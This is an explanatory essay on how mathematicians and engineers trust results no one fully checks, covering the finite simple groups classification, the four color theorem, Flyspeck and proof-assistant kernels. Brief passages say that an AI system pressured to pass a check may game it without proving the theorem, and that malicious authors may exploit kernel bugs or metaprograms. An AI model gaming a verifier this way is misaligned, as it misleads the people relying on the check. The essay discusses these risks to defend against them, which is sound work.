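# Trusting results humans cannot fully check in mathematics and engineering

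## Checking, understanding and trusting a result

Mathematicians and engineers regularly rely on results that no single person has checked in full. Some theorems have proofs that run to thousands of pages, and others depend on computer calculations too long for anyone to repeat by hand. Many teams write the software that flies a passenger jet, and nobody on those teams understands all of it. Both professions have ways to decide when to trust such a result. Mathematicians use programs that check a proof line by line, or ask for an answer in a form that is easy to confirm. Aviation regulators examine how a manufacturer specified, wrote and tested its software before they let the aircraft carry passengers. Deciding what to trust has become more urgent now that AI systems write proofs and programs faster than people can read them, and people may have to vouch for systems more capable than they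 are.

With a short proof, checking, understanding and trusting happen together, as in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result's prime factors are not on the list. Anyone who follows this argument has checked that the theorem is true, understands why, and has good reason to rely on it.

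With longer results, people can have checking, understanding or trust without the other two. An engineer who looks up an integral in a standard table can reasonably rely on it without checking it or knowing how it was derived. A computer can confirm a multiplication of two thousand-digit numbers without giving anyone any insight. People can also understand why a result is true before anyone has fully checked it. Carl Friedrich Gauss had a good idea why every polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers, but his 1799 proof depended on an unproved claim that a branch of a curve that enters a region of the plane must also leave it. Gauss wrote that nobody, to his knowledge, had ever doubted this, and offered to prove it on another occasion. The gap remained until 1920, and a contributor to *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, a 1994 collection of replies to an essay on rigour,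 told the story as a warning.

### Proof, specification and certification

In ordinary mathematical usage, a proof is an argument that leads from statements mathematicians already accept to a new one, in steps that a competent reader can confirm. Published proofs leave out many routine steps and cite other papers for results they need. A proof is surveyable if one competent person can read and check it from start to finish. In a formal proof, every step is written out and follows from stated axioms by a fixed rule that a computer can apply. People, and lately AI systems, write and check formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. A small part of each program, the kernel, checks every step.

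A specification is the exact statement of what someone has proved or requires, as opposed to what people had in mind. The two can differ in mathematics, where a definition may fail to capture the intended idea, and they differ often in engineering. The computer scientist John Rushby gives a useful breakdown. For an engineered system to deserve trust, according to Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, four claims have to hold:

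1. The requirements match what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions about the world are correct.
3. The specification (in his narrower sense, the description of how the system is to meet the requirements) does meet them.
4. The finished system follows the specification.

Engineers use "validation" for work on the first two claims and "verification" for work on the last two. Computers can do part of verification, because it compares one document with another or with program code. Validation compares a document with the outside world or with somebody's intentions, which no program can access directly.

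Rushby adds that only an omniscient being could know that all four claims are true. Engineers therefore aim for justified belief, and he defines assurance as the work of providing trustworthy grounds for it. Certification is the official decision, usually made by a regulator, that the grounds are good enough for the system to enter service. For airborne software, manufacturers usually assemble those grounds by following the guidance document DO-178C.

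### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians had already faced results too large to check in the classification of finite simple groups, which they proved mostly by hand, so computers did not create this problem.

A group is a collection of transformations that contains the result of doing any two in succession and, for each one, an inverse that undoes it. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Simple groups are those that do not break down into smaller pieces, and all finite groups are built from them, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem is that every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a group of Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Finding these groups was hard, but most of the proof goes into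 showing that there are no others.

Estimates of the proof's length range from 5,000 to 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who set out to rewrite it, put it at 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in some 500 articles by more than 100 authors, almost all from between 1950 and the early 1980s (quoted in Remmert and Waldecker, *Big mathematics*, 2026). The historian Alma Steingart gives a lower estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 300 to 500 articles (*A Group Theory of Group Theory*, 2012). Part of the disagreement is probably about what belongs to the proof, since many of the results it uses came from people who were not trying to classify anything.

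Gorenstein presented a plan in Chicago in 1972 that coordinated the work. The plan was to assume that the list is incomplete and consider the smallest simple group missing from it. Every smaller simple group is then on the list, which limits the internal structure the missing group can have. Gorenstein divided the possibilities into cases, noted which ones existing papers already covered, and left the rest for others to pick up. If every case ends in a contradiction or in a group already on the list, the list is complete. The plan let dozens of people work in parallel, but somebody had to keep track of which cases were finished. That was largely Gorenstein, whom Remmert and Waldecker describe as the key authority the community trusted. Specialists had, in principle, checked each article, but the whole proof was difficult or impossible for anyone to take in.

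Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors, dated the end of the work to the summer of 1980, though he also noted in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that at least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Gorenstein preferred February 1981. Both dates were too early, because the existing work on one case, the quasithin groups, was partial and unpublished, and Gorenstein had been misinformed about its state. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually closed the gap with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages, published in 2004. Shortly after Solomon had predicted in print that the volumes would appear in 2001 or 2002, the number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to reprimand him, saying that one can never assert that a theorem will be proved until it is. Solomon conceded the point in *Afterword to the article "A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups"* (2018).

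Other mathematicians had objected more broadly. In the 1994 *Responses*, the same contributor who told the Gauss story asked whether any expert claimed to have read and verified the whole proof. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Thomas Hales, 2014) quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who wrote in 2004 that he had been arguing for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem.

Group theorists, meanwhile, had been building on the classification since about 1980, Aschbacher wrote in a 2004 status report, part of which the history archive MacTutor reprints as *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*. He added that virtually none of the major problems open in their field before then remained open. They had some justification for relying on the classification. Specialists had gone over the individual papers, most of the gaps that came to light were closed quickly, and an error in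 such a heavily used list would probably have led to a visible contradiction somewhere. But Aschbacher admitted that proofs of some "well-known" results used in the argument did not exist in print, and Solomon noted in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018) that some of the articles cited others that never appeared. A user in 1990 therefore had decent grounds for believing the theorem but much weaker grounds for believing that a complete proof existed.

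After 2004, Koichiro Harada and Solomon dealt with another omitted case, according to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Solomon called the 2004 version a first draft in the abstract of a talk at Texas State University, *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023). The rewritten proof that he, Gorenstein and Lyons began in the early 1980s is to fill twelve volumes. In 2018 he hoped to finish it by 2023, but by that year ten volumes had been published.

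Then, on October 26, 2026, the company Axiom released a complete formal proof in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code. They found 34 places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that the list has no omissions. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the 1986 proof used an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. Mathematicians had relied for forty years on a correct result with a false step in its proof, and for the last 22 years most of them had thought the proof of the whole classification was complete.

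*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel has now checked every logical step. This does very little to help people understand the proof. Nobody is going to read 43.1 million lines, and anyone who wants to know why there are 26 sporadic groups and not 27 is better off reading the human-written papers, even though they contain errors.

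### The result and its producer

A mathematician who cited the classification of finite simple groups in 1985 because Gorenstein had declared it finished was trusting a person. Sometimes people can trust a result without trusting its source. Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97. One multiplication confirms this, whether the claim comes from a professor, a liar or a faulty computer program. When people can check an answer itself, and do so before using it, a wrong answer wastes their time but does no other harm. If the stranger claims instead that 8,053 has no factors other than itself and one, the claim is also true, but a single multiplication can't confirm it. The listener has to search for factors, ask for a proof, or decide whether to believe the stranger.

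Formal proof extends the first situation to statements like those in the second. Hales led a large collaboration, with contributors in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh, that produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. Hales (2022) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a formal proof of any of the smaller results they needed moved the project forward "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". He did not need to assess the contributors because the proof assistant checked their proofs.

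The distinction matters every day in AI-written mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% with some Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers could not have used OpenAI's reputation to identify those three, because OpenAI produced all 722.

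But the same post warns that readers should run further tests before they trust Lean code written by an AI system. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet done so systematically. An AI system under pressure to pass a check may find a way to pass it without proving the theorem, so a check that catches honest mistakes may not be adequate against a system that searches for weaknesses in the check. A check also covers only what the formal statement expresses. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) reports on a Lean project that built on a formal version of the classification, and argues that after the kernel has finished, someone must still judge whether the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. People go back to trusting experts for that judgment.

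### Four questions for any mechanism

Proof assistants, easily checked answers and aircraft certification all give people grounds for relying on something they have not fully checked. They do it in different ways, and four questions bring out the differences:

1. What do people still take on trust?
2. What must a human still read?
3. How does the mechanism fail?
4. Does it depend on the producer's competence or good faith?

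The natural baseline is ordinary refereeing, in which a journal asks one or two specialists to read a paper before publishing it. Readers trust that the referees did the work and that the cited papers are sound. Humans have to read everything. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was so large that different people read different parts, and only a few, Gorenstein above all, were checking how the parts fit together, which is how the gap in the quasithin case was missed. A referee who overlooks a false step sends the editor the same recommendation as one who has read a sound paper, and the error can stay in the literature until someone has a reason to go back to it. A good referee can make up for some lack of competence in an author, but a lack of good faith is harder to make up for, because referees look for honest mistakes and have little defence against an author who knows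 where the weak step is and hides it.

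## Proofs too long to survey: the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Refereeing depends on the referee being able to read the paper. The classification of finite simple groups made this difficult, but specialists did at least read its parts. In 1976, before the classification was finished, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colors. Their proof of this four color theorem included calculations that nobody could read, because only a computer could carry them out. The proof of the Kepler conjecture that Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 depended on far more computation.

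Whether one person can survey a proof is a practical question, since a reader with unlimited time and patience could check any finite proof. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, reports Appel and Haken's estimate that someone working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check by hand the computer's output for one of their more difficult cases. They had roughly two thousand cases, though most were easier. Some parts of a proof may also be surveyable when others are not, so it makes sense to ask who has read each part.

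### How the four color proof works

Every accepted proof of the four color theorem follows a plan that Alfred Kempe published in 1879 and got wrong in one place. The plan starts by supposing that some maps need five colors and taking one with as few countries as possible, so every map with fewer countries needs at most four. The proof only has to consider maps where exactly three countries meet at each corner. If more than three meet at a corner, one can cover it with a small new country, color the new map, and then delete the added country.

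The plan relies on configurations, which are small groups of neighbouring countries. A configuration is reducible if a four-colouring of the rest of the map always leads to a four-colouring of the whole, perhaps after swapping some colours outside the group. The smallest counterexample cannot contain a reducible configuration, because the rest of the map would be smaller and therefore four-colourable, and so the whole map would be too. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, there can be no smallest counterexample, so the theorem is true.

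Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five sides. Countries with two or three sides are reducible because their neighbours use at most three colours. A country with four sides may have neighbours coloured red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. Kempe considered the chain of all countries that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green countries. If this chain misses the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the chain frees blue. For a country with five sides, Kempe made two such swaps at once, but Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the first swap can disturb the chain that the second depends on.

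Later mathematicians gave up on the single pentagon and looked for larger reducible configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff found an important one, a diamond of four pentagons. The six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen extend after colours are swapped. The number of colourings grows quickly as the ring gets larger, to 2,461 for a ring of ten countries and 199,291 for a ring of fourteen.

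Mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable by discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch invented. Each country with *k* sides gets a charge of 6 − *k*. By Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and corners, the charges on the whole map always add up to 12. Wilson works through an early example, due to Paul Wernicke, in which the set consists of countries with two, three or four sides, a pentagon next to a pentagon, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. If a map contained none of these, only the pentagons would have positive charge, 1 each, and all their neighbours would have at least seven sides. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of a unit to each neighbour, which leaves the pentagon with zero. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need at least six pentagons around it to end above zero, but then two of the pentagons would touch. Larger countries start even lower,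 and the same reasoning covers them. No country would then have positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12, so the set is unavoidable.

Wernicke's argument fits in a paragraph because his set doesn't have to be reducible. A set that is both unavoidable and reducible has to be much more complicated. E. F. Moore constructed a map in which every reducible configuration has a ring of at least twelve countries, so any proof of this type has to deal with a ring at least that large. A ring of twelve has 22,144 colourings. Wilson concludes that nobody is likely to find a proof along these lines without a computer.

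### The 1976 proof

Appel and Haken designed their discharging procedure by hand. The final version had 487 rules for moving charge, and they checked about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand to show that it worked. The computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility in about 1,200 hours. When a configuration took too long to test, they replaced it with others, which were usually easy to find. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, a 2025 paper on human and machine contributions to discovery, stresses that the computer only checked a finite list that people had already drawn up. That is a fair description of the finished proof, but Appel and Haken said that during the search their program had produced cleverer strategies than they would have tried.

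Appel's and Haken's families helped check the result. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed work and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days to repair. Haken found this reassuring because if a configuration turned out not to be reducible, others could replace it, so one bad case could not invalidate the proof. His argument works well for scattered errors, but a mistake in the testing program could have affected hundreds of configurations at once.

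The preprint listed 1,936 configurations. The authors removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones on the list, leaving 1,482 in the version that the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* published in 1977, with a further 450 pages on microfiche. One referee, Frank Allaire, had better methods for testing reducibility than the authors did. The other, Jean Mayer, went through the discharging argument with Appel step by step.

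The part of the proof done by hand proved harder to check than the computer part, although most critics objected to the computer. Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student in Germany, checked about 40% of the discharging part in the year he had for his master's thesis, and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas also tried to verify the proof, but gave up after a week. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand. More than ten years later, Steinberger (2009) came to the same conclusion about the discharging argument in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*. Anyone with a computer can write a second program to test the configurations, but rechecking 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand takes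 months of tedious work and earns little credit.

### From 633 configurations to a formal proof

Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published their own proof in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and used a computer for both parts. They wrote the unavoidability argument as about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person can read and check each line, but Thomas admitted that he and his co-authors lacked the persistence to check them all. Thomas's students Tom Fowler and Christopher Heckman each verified one half of the computer work, and Gašper Fijavž, a student of another mathematician, confirmed both halves with his own programs.

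According to Thomas, the only things left to take on trust were the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) and the hardware. He thought a computer error was far less likely to appear in the same way on every machine than a person was to slip while checking as many cases. Gonthier replies in the 2008 article *Formal Proof* that running the same code again is weak evidence, because "computer" errors are usually programming mistakes, which every run repeats. The students' separate programs partly address this objection, but they would not reveal a mistake in the description that all the programmers worked from.

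Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, began in 2000 by proving part of the 1997 code correct in the proof assistant Coq. He succeeded, but this left open whether he had proved the right thing about the code. He decided that only formalizing the whole theorem would settle that, and he finished in 2005. For reducibility, he wrote a testing program inside Coq and proved once, for all configurations, that if the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. Coq then runs the program on each of the 633 configurations. The largest require about 20 million cases each, but the written proof for a configuration is only a few lines long.

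The formal proof has about 60,000 lines. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, explains that a reader needs only around 200 of them to know whether it proves the theorem. These lines define the real numbers, maps, regions and adjacency. The definitions require care. Suppose four square countries meet at a point and a fifth country surrounds them. If countries that touch only at a corner counted as adjacent, all five would need different colours, and the theorem would be false. It would also be false if a country could consist of separate pieces.

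People still have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built Coq. This resembles Thomas's list, except that nobody has to trust a program written specially for the four color theorem. Other people use the remaining components constantly for other purposes, so a fault in them has many more chances to come to light. (Why Coq's small kernel deserves more trust than other programs is a matter for the next section.)

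Nobody has since found an accepted proof that a person could survey. Steinberger used a simpler kind of reducibility, and needed 2,822 configurations. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, prove a stronger theorem, that the number of places where one can simplify a map grows in proportion to the size of the map. This gives a much faster way to colour large maps, but the proof uses more than 8,200 configurations and takes a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores. It has no formal version, and they explain that a proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of C++, which they chose because the computation is so large. They ask readers to check the algorithms on paper, compare them with the code, and run it. They also had Gemini, Google's AI model, check the code, though they point out that this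 guarantees nothing. Readers therefore have to trust this proof in much the same way as the 1997 one.

In *A Constructive Proof of the Four Color Theorem*, Ding (2026) claims to prove the theorem without any computer enumeration. Inoue and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated October 2026, still write that all correct proofs use computers, and note that people have been publishing incorrect proofs for more than a century.

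### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that by accepting Appel and Haken's proof, mathematicians had changed what they meant by proof. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. Proofs are surveyable. A mathematician can look a proof over and become convinced by following it.
2. Nobody has surveyed the whole of Appel and Haken's proof, because the details of the reducibility part exist only as the work of a computer.
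3. Mathematicians nevertheless accept the theorem as proved.
4. Their evidence for the missing part is that a computer ran and reported success. How far to trust such a report depends on facts about machines and programs, which people learn from experience.

Tymoczko accepted the four color theorem but concluded that either it lacks a proof in the traditional sense or the sense of "proof" has changed, and that mathematics now contains partly empirical knowledge, as physics does. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, although there are better reasons to believe a computer.

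Paul Teller denied the first premise in *Computer Proof* (1980). He argued that people need to survey a proof to find out that it is one, but that being surveyable is not part of the concept of proof. An argument too long for anyone to read in a lifetime is still a proof if every step follows. On this view, Appel and Haken introduced a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), accepted that the evidence for the theorem is partly empirical but denied that this was new. Anyone who uses a calculation in a proof, even one done with a pencil, assumes that the method is sound, that the procedure carries it out correctly, that the person or machine follows the procedure, and that the reported answer is the one obtained. Some of these assumptions rest on experience. Detlefsen and Luker thus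 challenge an assumption behind Tymoczko's first premise, that a proof people can survey gives them knowledge free of empirical assumptions.

Tyler Burge objected to the fourth premise in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt, and need not first gather evidence that the source is reliable. On this view, a mathematician has to see the computer's output, just as a reader has to see a printed proof, but seeing it is not part of the justification in either case. Someone can therefore know the four color theorem from a computer without that knowledge being empirical.

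Teller seems right about the concept of proof. If proofs had to be surveyable by definition, adding enough routine detail to a proof could stop it from being one. But his reply leaves open how good the new way of checking is, and users of the theorem need to know that most. Burge's entitlement lapses once there is a reason for doubt, and there nearly always is one for a long program that nobody has examined. Detlefsen and Luker's list is the most useful of the three replies in practice, because it separates the places where an error can enter. Gonthier's formal proof deals with the first two, the method and the program, but we still have to trust machines in the ordinary way to execute the program and report the result. The second premise also turned out to be incomplete, because Schmidt's year of work showed that much of what Appel and Haken did by hand had not been independently checked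 either.

### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler stated in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. The pyramid arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%.

Like the proof of the four color theorem, this one reduces infinitely many possibilities to a finite list, which a computer eliminates one by one. It starts by cutting space into cells, which turns the conjecture into a question about one ball and the balls close to it. In the version that Hales and his collaborators later formalized, the balls have radius 1, and each neighbour of the central ball gets a score. The score is 1 if the two balls touch (their centres are 2 apart), and it falls linearly to 0 when the centres are 2.52 apart. The key claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. Any cluster that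 exceeded 12 could be drawn as a network of points and lines with a long list of special properties, which Hales called a tame graph. A computer lists all the tame graphs and shows that no real arrangement of balls could fit any of them.

That last step involves lengths and angles, whereas the four color programs need only whole numbers. Computers round off most real numbers, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, in which the program calculates with a range certain to contain the true value. The original proof had about 300 pages of text. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, by Hales, Harrison and colleagues, reports that Hales's code ran to more than 50,000 lines and that Ferguson repeated many of the calculations with 137,000 lines of his own. The 1997 proof of the four color theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines of code.

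The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who did most of their work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. They tested particular claims in detail, with some computer experiments, and found them essentially correct every time. But the proof contained many inequalities with little structure connecting them, which the referees said made it hard for people to check every step reliably. They only glanced at the Java program that listed the tame graphs, which was over 2,000 lines long. Hales recalls that the referees eventually became exhausted and quit.

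In 2003 Gábor Fejes Tóth, the head of the panel, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The figure expressed their confidence after checking a sample of the proof's claims, not the share of the proof they had checked. In their published statement, they specified that they believed the approach was essentially correct and led to optimization problems small enough for a computer to solve. They had much less evidence that Hales and Ferguson's programs had solved those problems correctly.

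The *Annals* published a version of the proof in 2005, and the full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, although the referees had not fully certified it. The editors of the *Annals* also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine how the authors had eliminated or minimized sources of error. For that part, the journal would rely on process evidence, meaning evidence about how people made and reviewed something, as aviation regulators do with software.

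### How Flyspeck divided the work

Hales was frustrated by the delay, and in January 2003 he announced a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof that would not depend on referees at all. The Flyspeck team declared it complete on August 10, 2014. By Hales's estimate it had taken 20 years of work, if one adds up everybody's time, and the proof scripts came to about half a million lines. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describe four parts:

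| Part | What the team had to verify | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The ordinary mathematical argument | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | That a list of 18,762 graphs is complete | Isabelle | A few hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Close to a thousand inequalities, split into more than 23,000 | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours |
| Linear programs | That 43,078 systems of linear inequalities have no solution | HOL Light | About 15 hours |

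Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the Java program in Isabelle and proved that the new version misses no tame graph. Isabelle then ran the program, which went through about two billion graphs, and compared the results with the list.

The nonlinear inequalities took longest because HOL Light treats every arithmetic operation as a small theorem and never uses the processor's rounded arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who did this part, also had to keep the intervals narrow enough to be useful. Hales, Adams and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function *x* − arctan *x* for *x* between 1 and 2. Simple interval arithmetic places its values between −0.11 and 1.22, which leaves open whether the function is always positive. A method that also uses the function's derivatives places them between 0.108 and 0.927, which shows that it is. Where the bounds were still too wide, the program divided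 the range into smaller boxes and tried again. A second run at Radboud University took six days and gave identical results.

The linear programs were easier because an ordinary solver outside HOL Light could do the hard part. For each system of inequalities, the solver found multipliers that made the inequalities add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.2974. HOL Light only had to multiply and add, so nobody had to trust the solver.

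### What Flyspeck found and what it left open

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious problem was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. Hales had assumed that he could always deform certain regions until their boundaries were simple polygons, and had overlooked that a nearby ball might block the movement. The theorem was still true, but repairing the proof took a new argument of more than ten pages. The team also found a bug in the Java program. It had not affected the original output, but it had left two graphs out of an early draft of the revised proof. The referees were right to be confident in the theorem, but they had missed an incomplete argument in its proof.

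Flyspeck verified a different proof from the 1998 one, however. Christian Marchal found a better way to divide up space in 2007, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. The text had grown to nearly 600 pages as he added detail for the formal version. Marchal's method made it much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. Hales writes in his retrospective that by the end the team had replaced the entire collection of inequalities. Hales, Adams and colleagues therefore say that they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code. The Kepler conjecture is true, so any other mistakes in the original proof are now mostly of historical interest.

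The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is in several parts. In a single session, HOL Light checked a theorem that the conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the classification of tame graphs is correct. HOL Light proved the inequalities in many separate sessions, and the team joined the results in a specially modified version of HOL Light. The classification was proved in Isabelle, partly by running a program. HOL Light could not easily import that proof because its kernel does not allow proof by running a program. Members of the team therefore translated the statement of the classification, and every definition it relies on, from Isabelle to HOL Light by hand, and HOL Light accepts the translated statement as an assumption.

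Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". It is rote copying with no mathematical reasoning, and both systems generate the long list of graphs from the same file. But if a definition changed meaning in translation, the two proofs could both be correct and still not fit together, and neither kernel would detect the mismatch. Someone therefore has to read the two statements side by side. An auditor should also run the scripts, look for unauthorized axioms, and check that the final statement matches what people understand by the Kepler conjecture. Mark Adams managed part of the project and replayed the proof of its main statement in a third system, HOL Zero. He advises auditors to assume that the authors were malicious, because showing that an innocent mistake is unlikely does not rule out fraud.

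In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Solovyev took steps towards moving the classification into HOL Light. Solovyev estimated from experiments that the computation might take about 3,000 hours. The work was still unfinished when Hales wrote his retrospective in 2022. It had produced another translation of the definitions, made partly by hand, which somebody still had to compare with his own.

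## Proof assistants and the small trusted checker

People who audit Flyspeck or Gonthier's proof can skip most of the text because a proof assistant's kernel has checked every step. The rest of the proof assistant is a large program with search procedures, a library of earlier results and, recently, AI systems attached. Any of these may contain mistakes. If the kernel is correct, such mistakes can waste time or make a proof fail, but they can't get a false statement accepted as a theorem.

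### Theorems that only the rules can create

Robin Milner found one way to do this in the 1970s, for a proof assistant called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). He designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can define an abstract type, a kind of data that only a few chosen functions can create. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how this protects the kernel from the rest of the program. Theorems have an abstract type, and only the logic's rules of inference can create them. Other parts of the program can apply the rules in any order but have no other way to produce a theorem. HOL Light and Isabelle both use this design. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code.

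A short proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" shows what the kernel does. In the lines below, ∧ means "and", and ⊢ separates the assumptions on its left from the conclusion on its right.

1. A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B (any statement follows from itself)
2. A ∧ B ⊢ A (take the left half of line 1)
3. A ∧ B ⊢ B (take the right half of line 1)
4. A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A (join line 3 to line 2)
5. ⊢ (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A) (turn the assumption into an "if")

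Each line is a theorem that one rule produced, using earlier theorems if the rule needs them. (HOL Light builds its rules for "and" out of simpler ones, so its kernel takes more steps than this.) Suppose a faulty search program tries to drop the assumption from line 3 and derive B outright. No rule allows that step, so the program gets an error message instead of a theorem. Once line 5 exists, the computer can discard the first four lines, because only the rules could have produced line 5.

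### Proofs that anyone can recheck

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had taken a different approach in the late 1960s with a system called Automath. The proof assistant writes out the complete proof as data, called a proof object, and a small separate program checks it. People now call this the de Bruijn criterion: a proof assistant should produce proofs that an independent checker can verify, and the checker should be simple enough for a sceptic to read or even write. Lean and Rocq both produce proof objects.

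In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The small theorem above therefore has a one-line proof object:

`fun h : A ∧ B => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

This is a function that takes a pair *h* and returns the same pair with its halves swapped. The kernel works out the type of the expression, starting with its innermost parts. Since *h* is a proof of A ∧ B, its second half is a proof of B and its first half is a proof of A. The new pair is therefore a proof of B ∧ A, and the whole function is a proof of (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A). The kernel compares this with the stated theorem and accepts the proof because they match. Without the swap, the function would be a proof of (A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and the kernel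 would reject it.

Comparing two types is harder when they contain calculations. A kernel has to treat a statement about 2 + 2 as a statement about 4, and in a long proof it may have to run a whole program to check whether two expressions are equal. Gonthier relied on this when he had Coq test 633 configurations. A kernel that can do this is much larger than HOL Light's and has more places for a bug.

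Paulson objects to both the large kernels and the stored proofs. He compares keeping proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down, and he says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. He is right that proof objects can be large. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of that proof's object as 61.6 gigabytes, although one checker checked it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads.

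A stored proof is safer to handle, which matters when there is reason to suspect the author. To recheck an LCF proof, someone has to run the author's script alongside the kernel and rely on the programming language to keep the two apart. A stored proof is data and doesn't run. People can copy it to another machine and give it to a checker written by someone who has had no contact with the author.

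### Why the prover's honesty hardly matters

Hales did not have to assess Flyspeck's contributors, because a kernel checks only the proof. It can likewise check proofs from a program that tries random steps, or from an AI system whose developers reward it for every accepted proof, without anyone having to assess the source. The search can take years or cost millions of dollars, and can use methods that nobody understands, without affecting the check. A referee, by contrast, will reasonably spend less time on the routine parts of a paper if they know its author is careful.

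This holds as long as the kernel has no bugs. A faulty kernel will accept an honest mistake only if the mistake happens to hit a bug, but someone looking for a bug can try thousands of odd expressions until one works. The Lean Language Reference makes a similar distinction in *Validating a Lean Proof* between honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, and malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit the system.

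A malicious author can also attack parts of Lean other than the kernel. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean reads the file and normally help construct proofs. A metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, so it can interfere with Lean directly, without needing a subtle logical error. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user supplies a file with the theorem to be proved. Comparator processes the author's code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the author proved the statement in the user's file, used only axioms that the user permits, and produced a proof that the kernel accepts.

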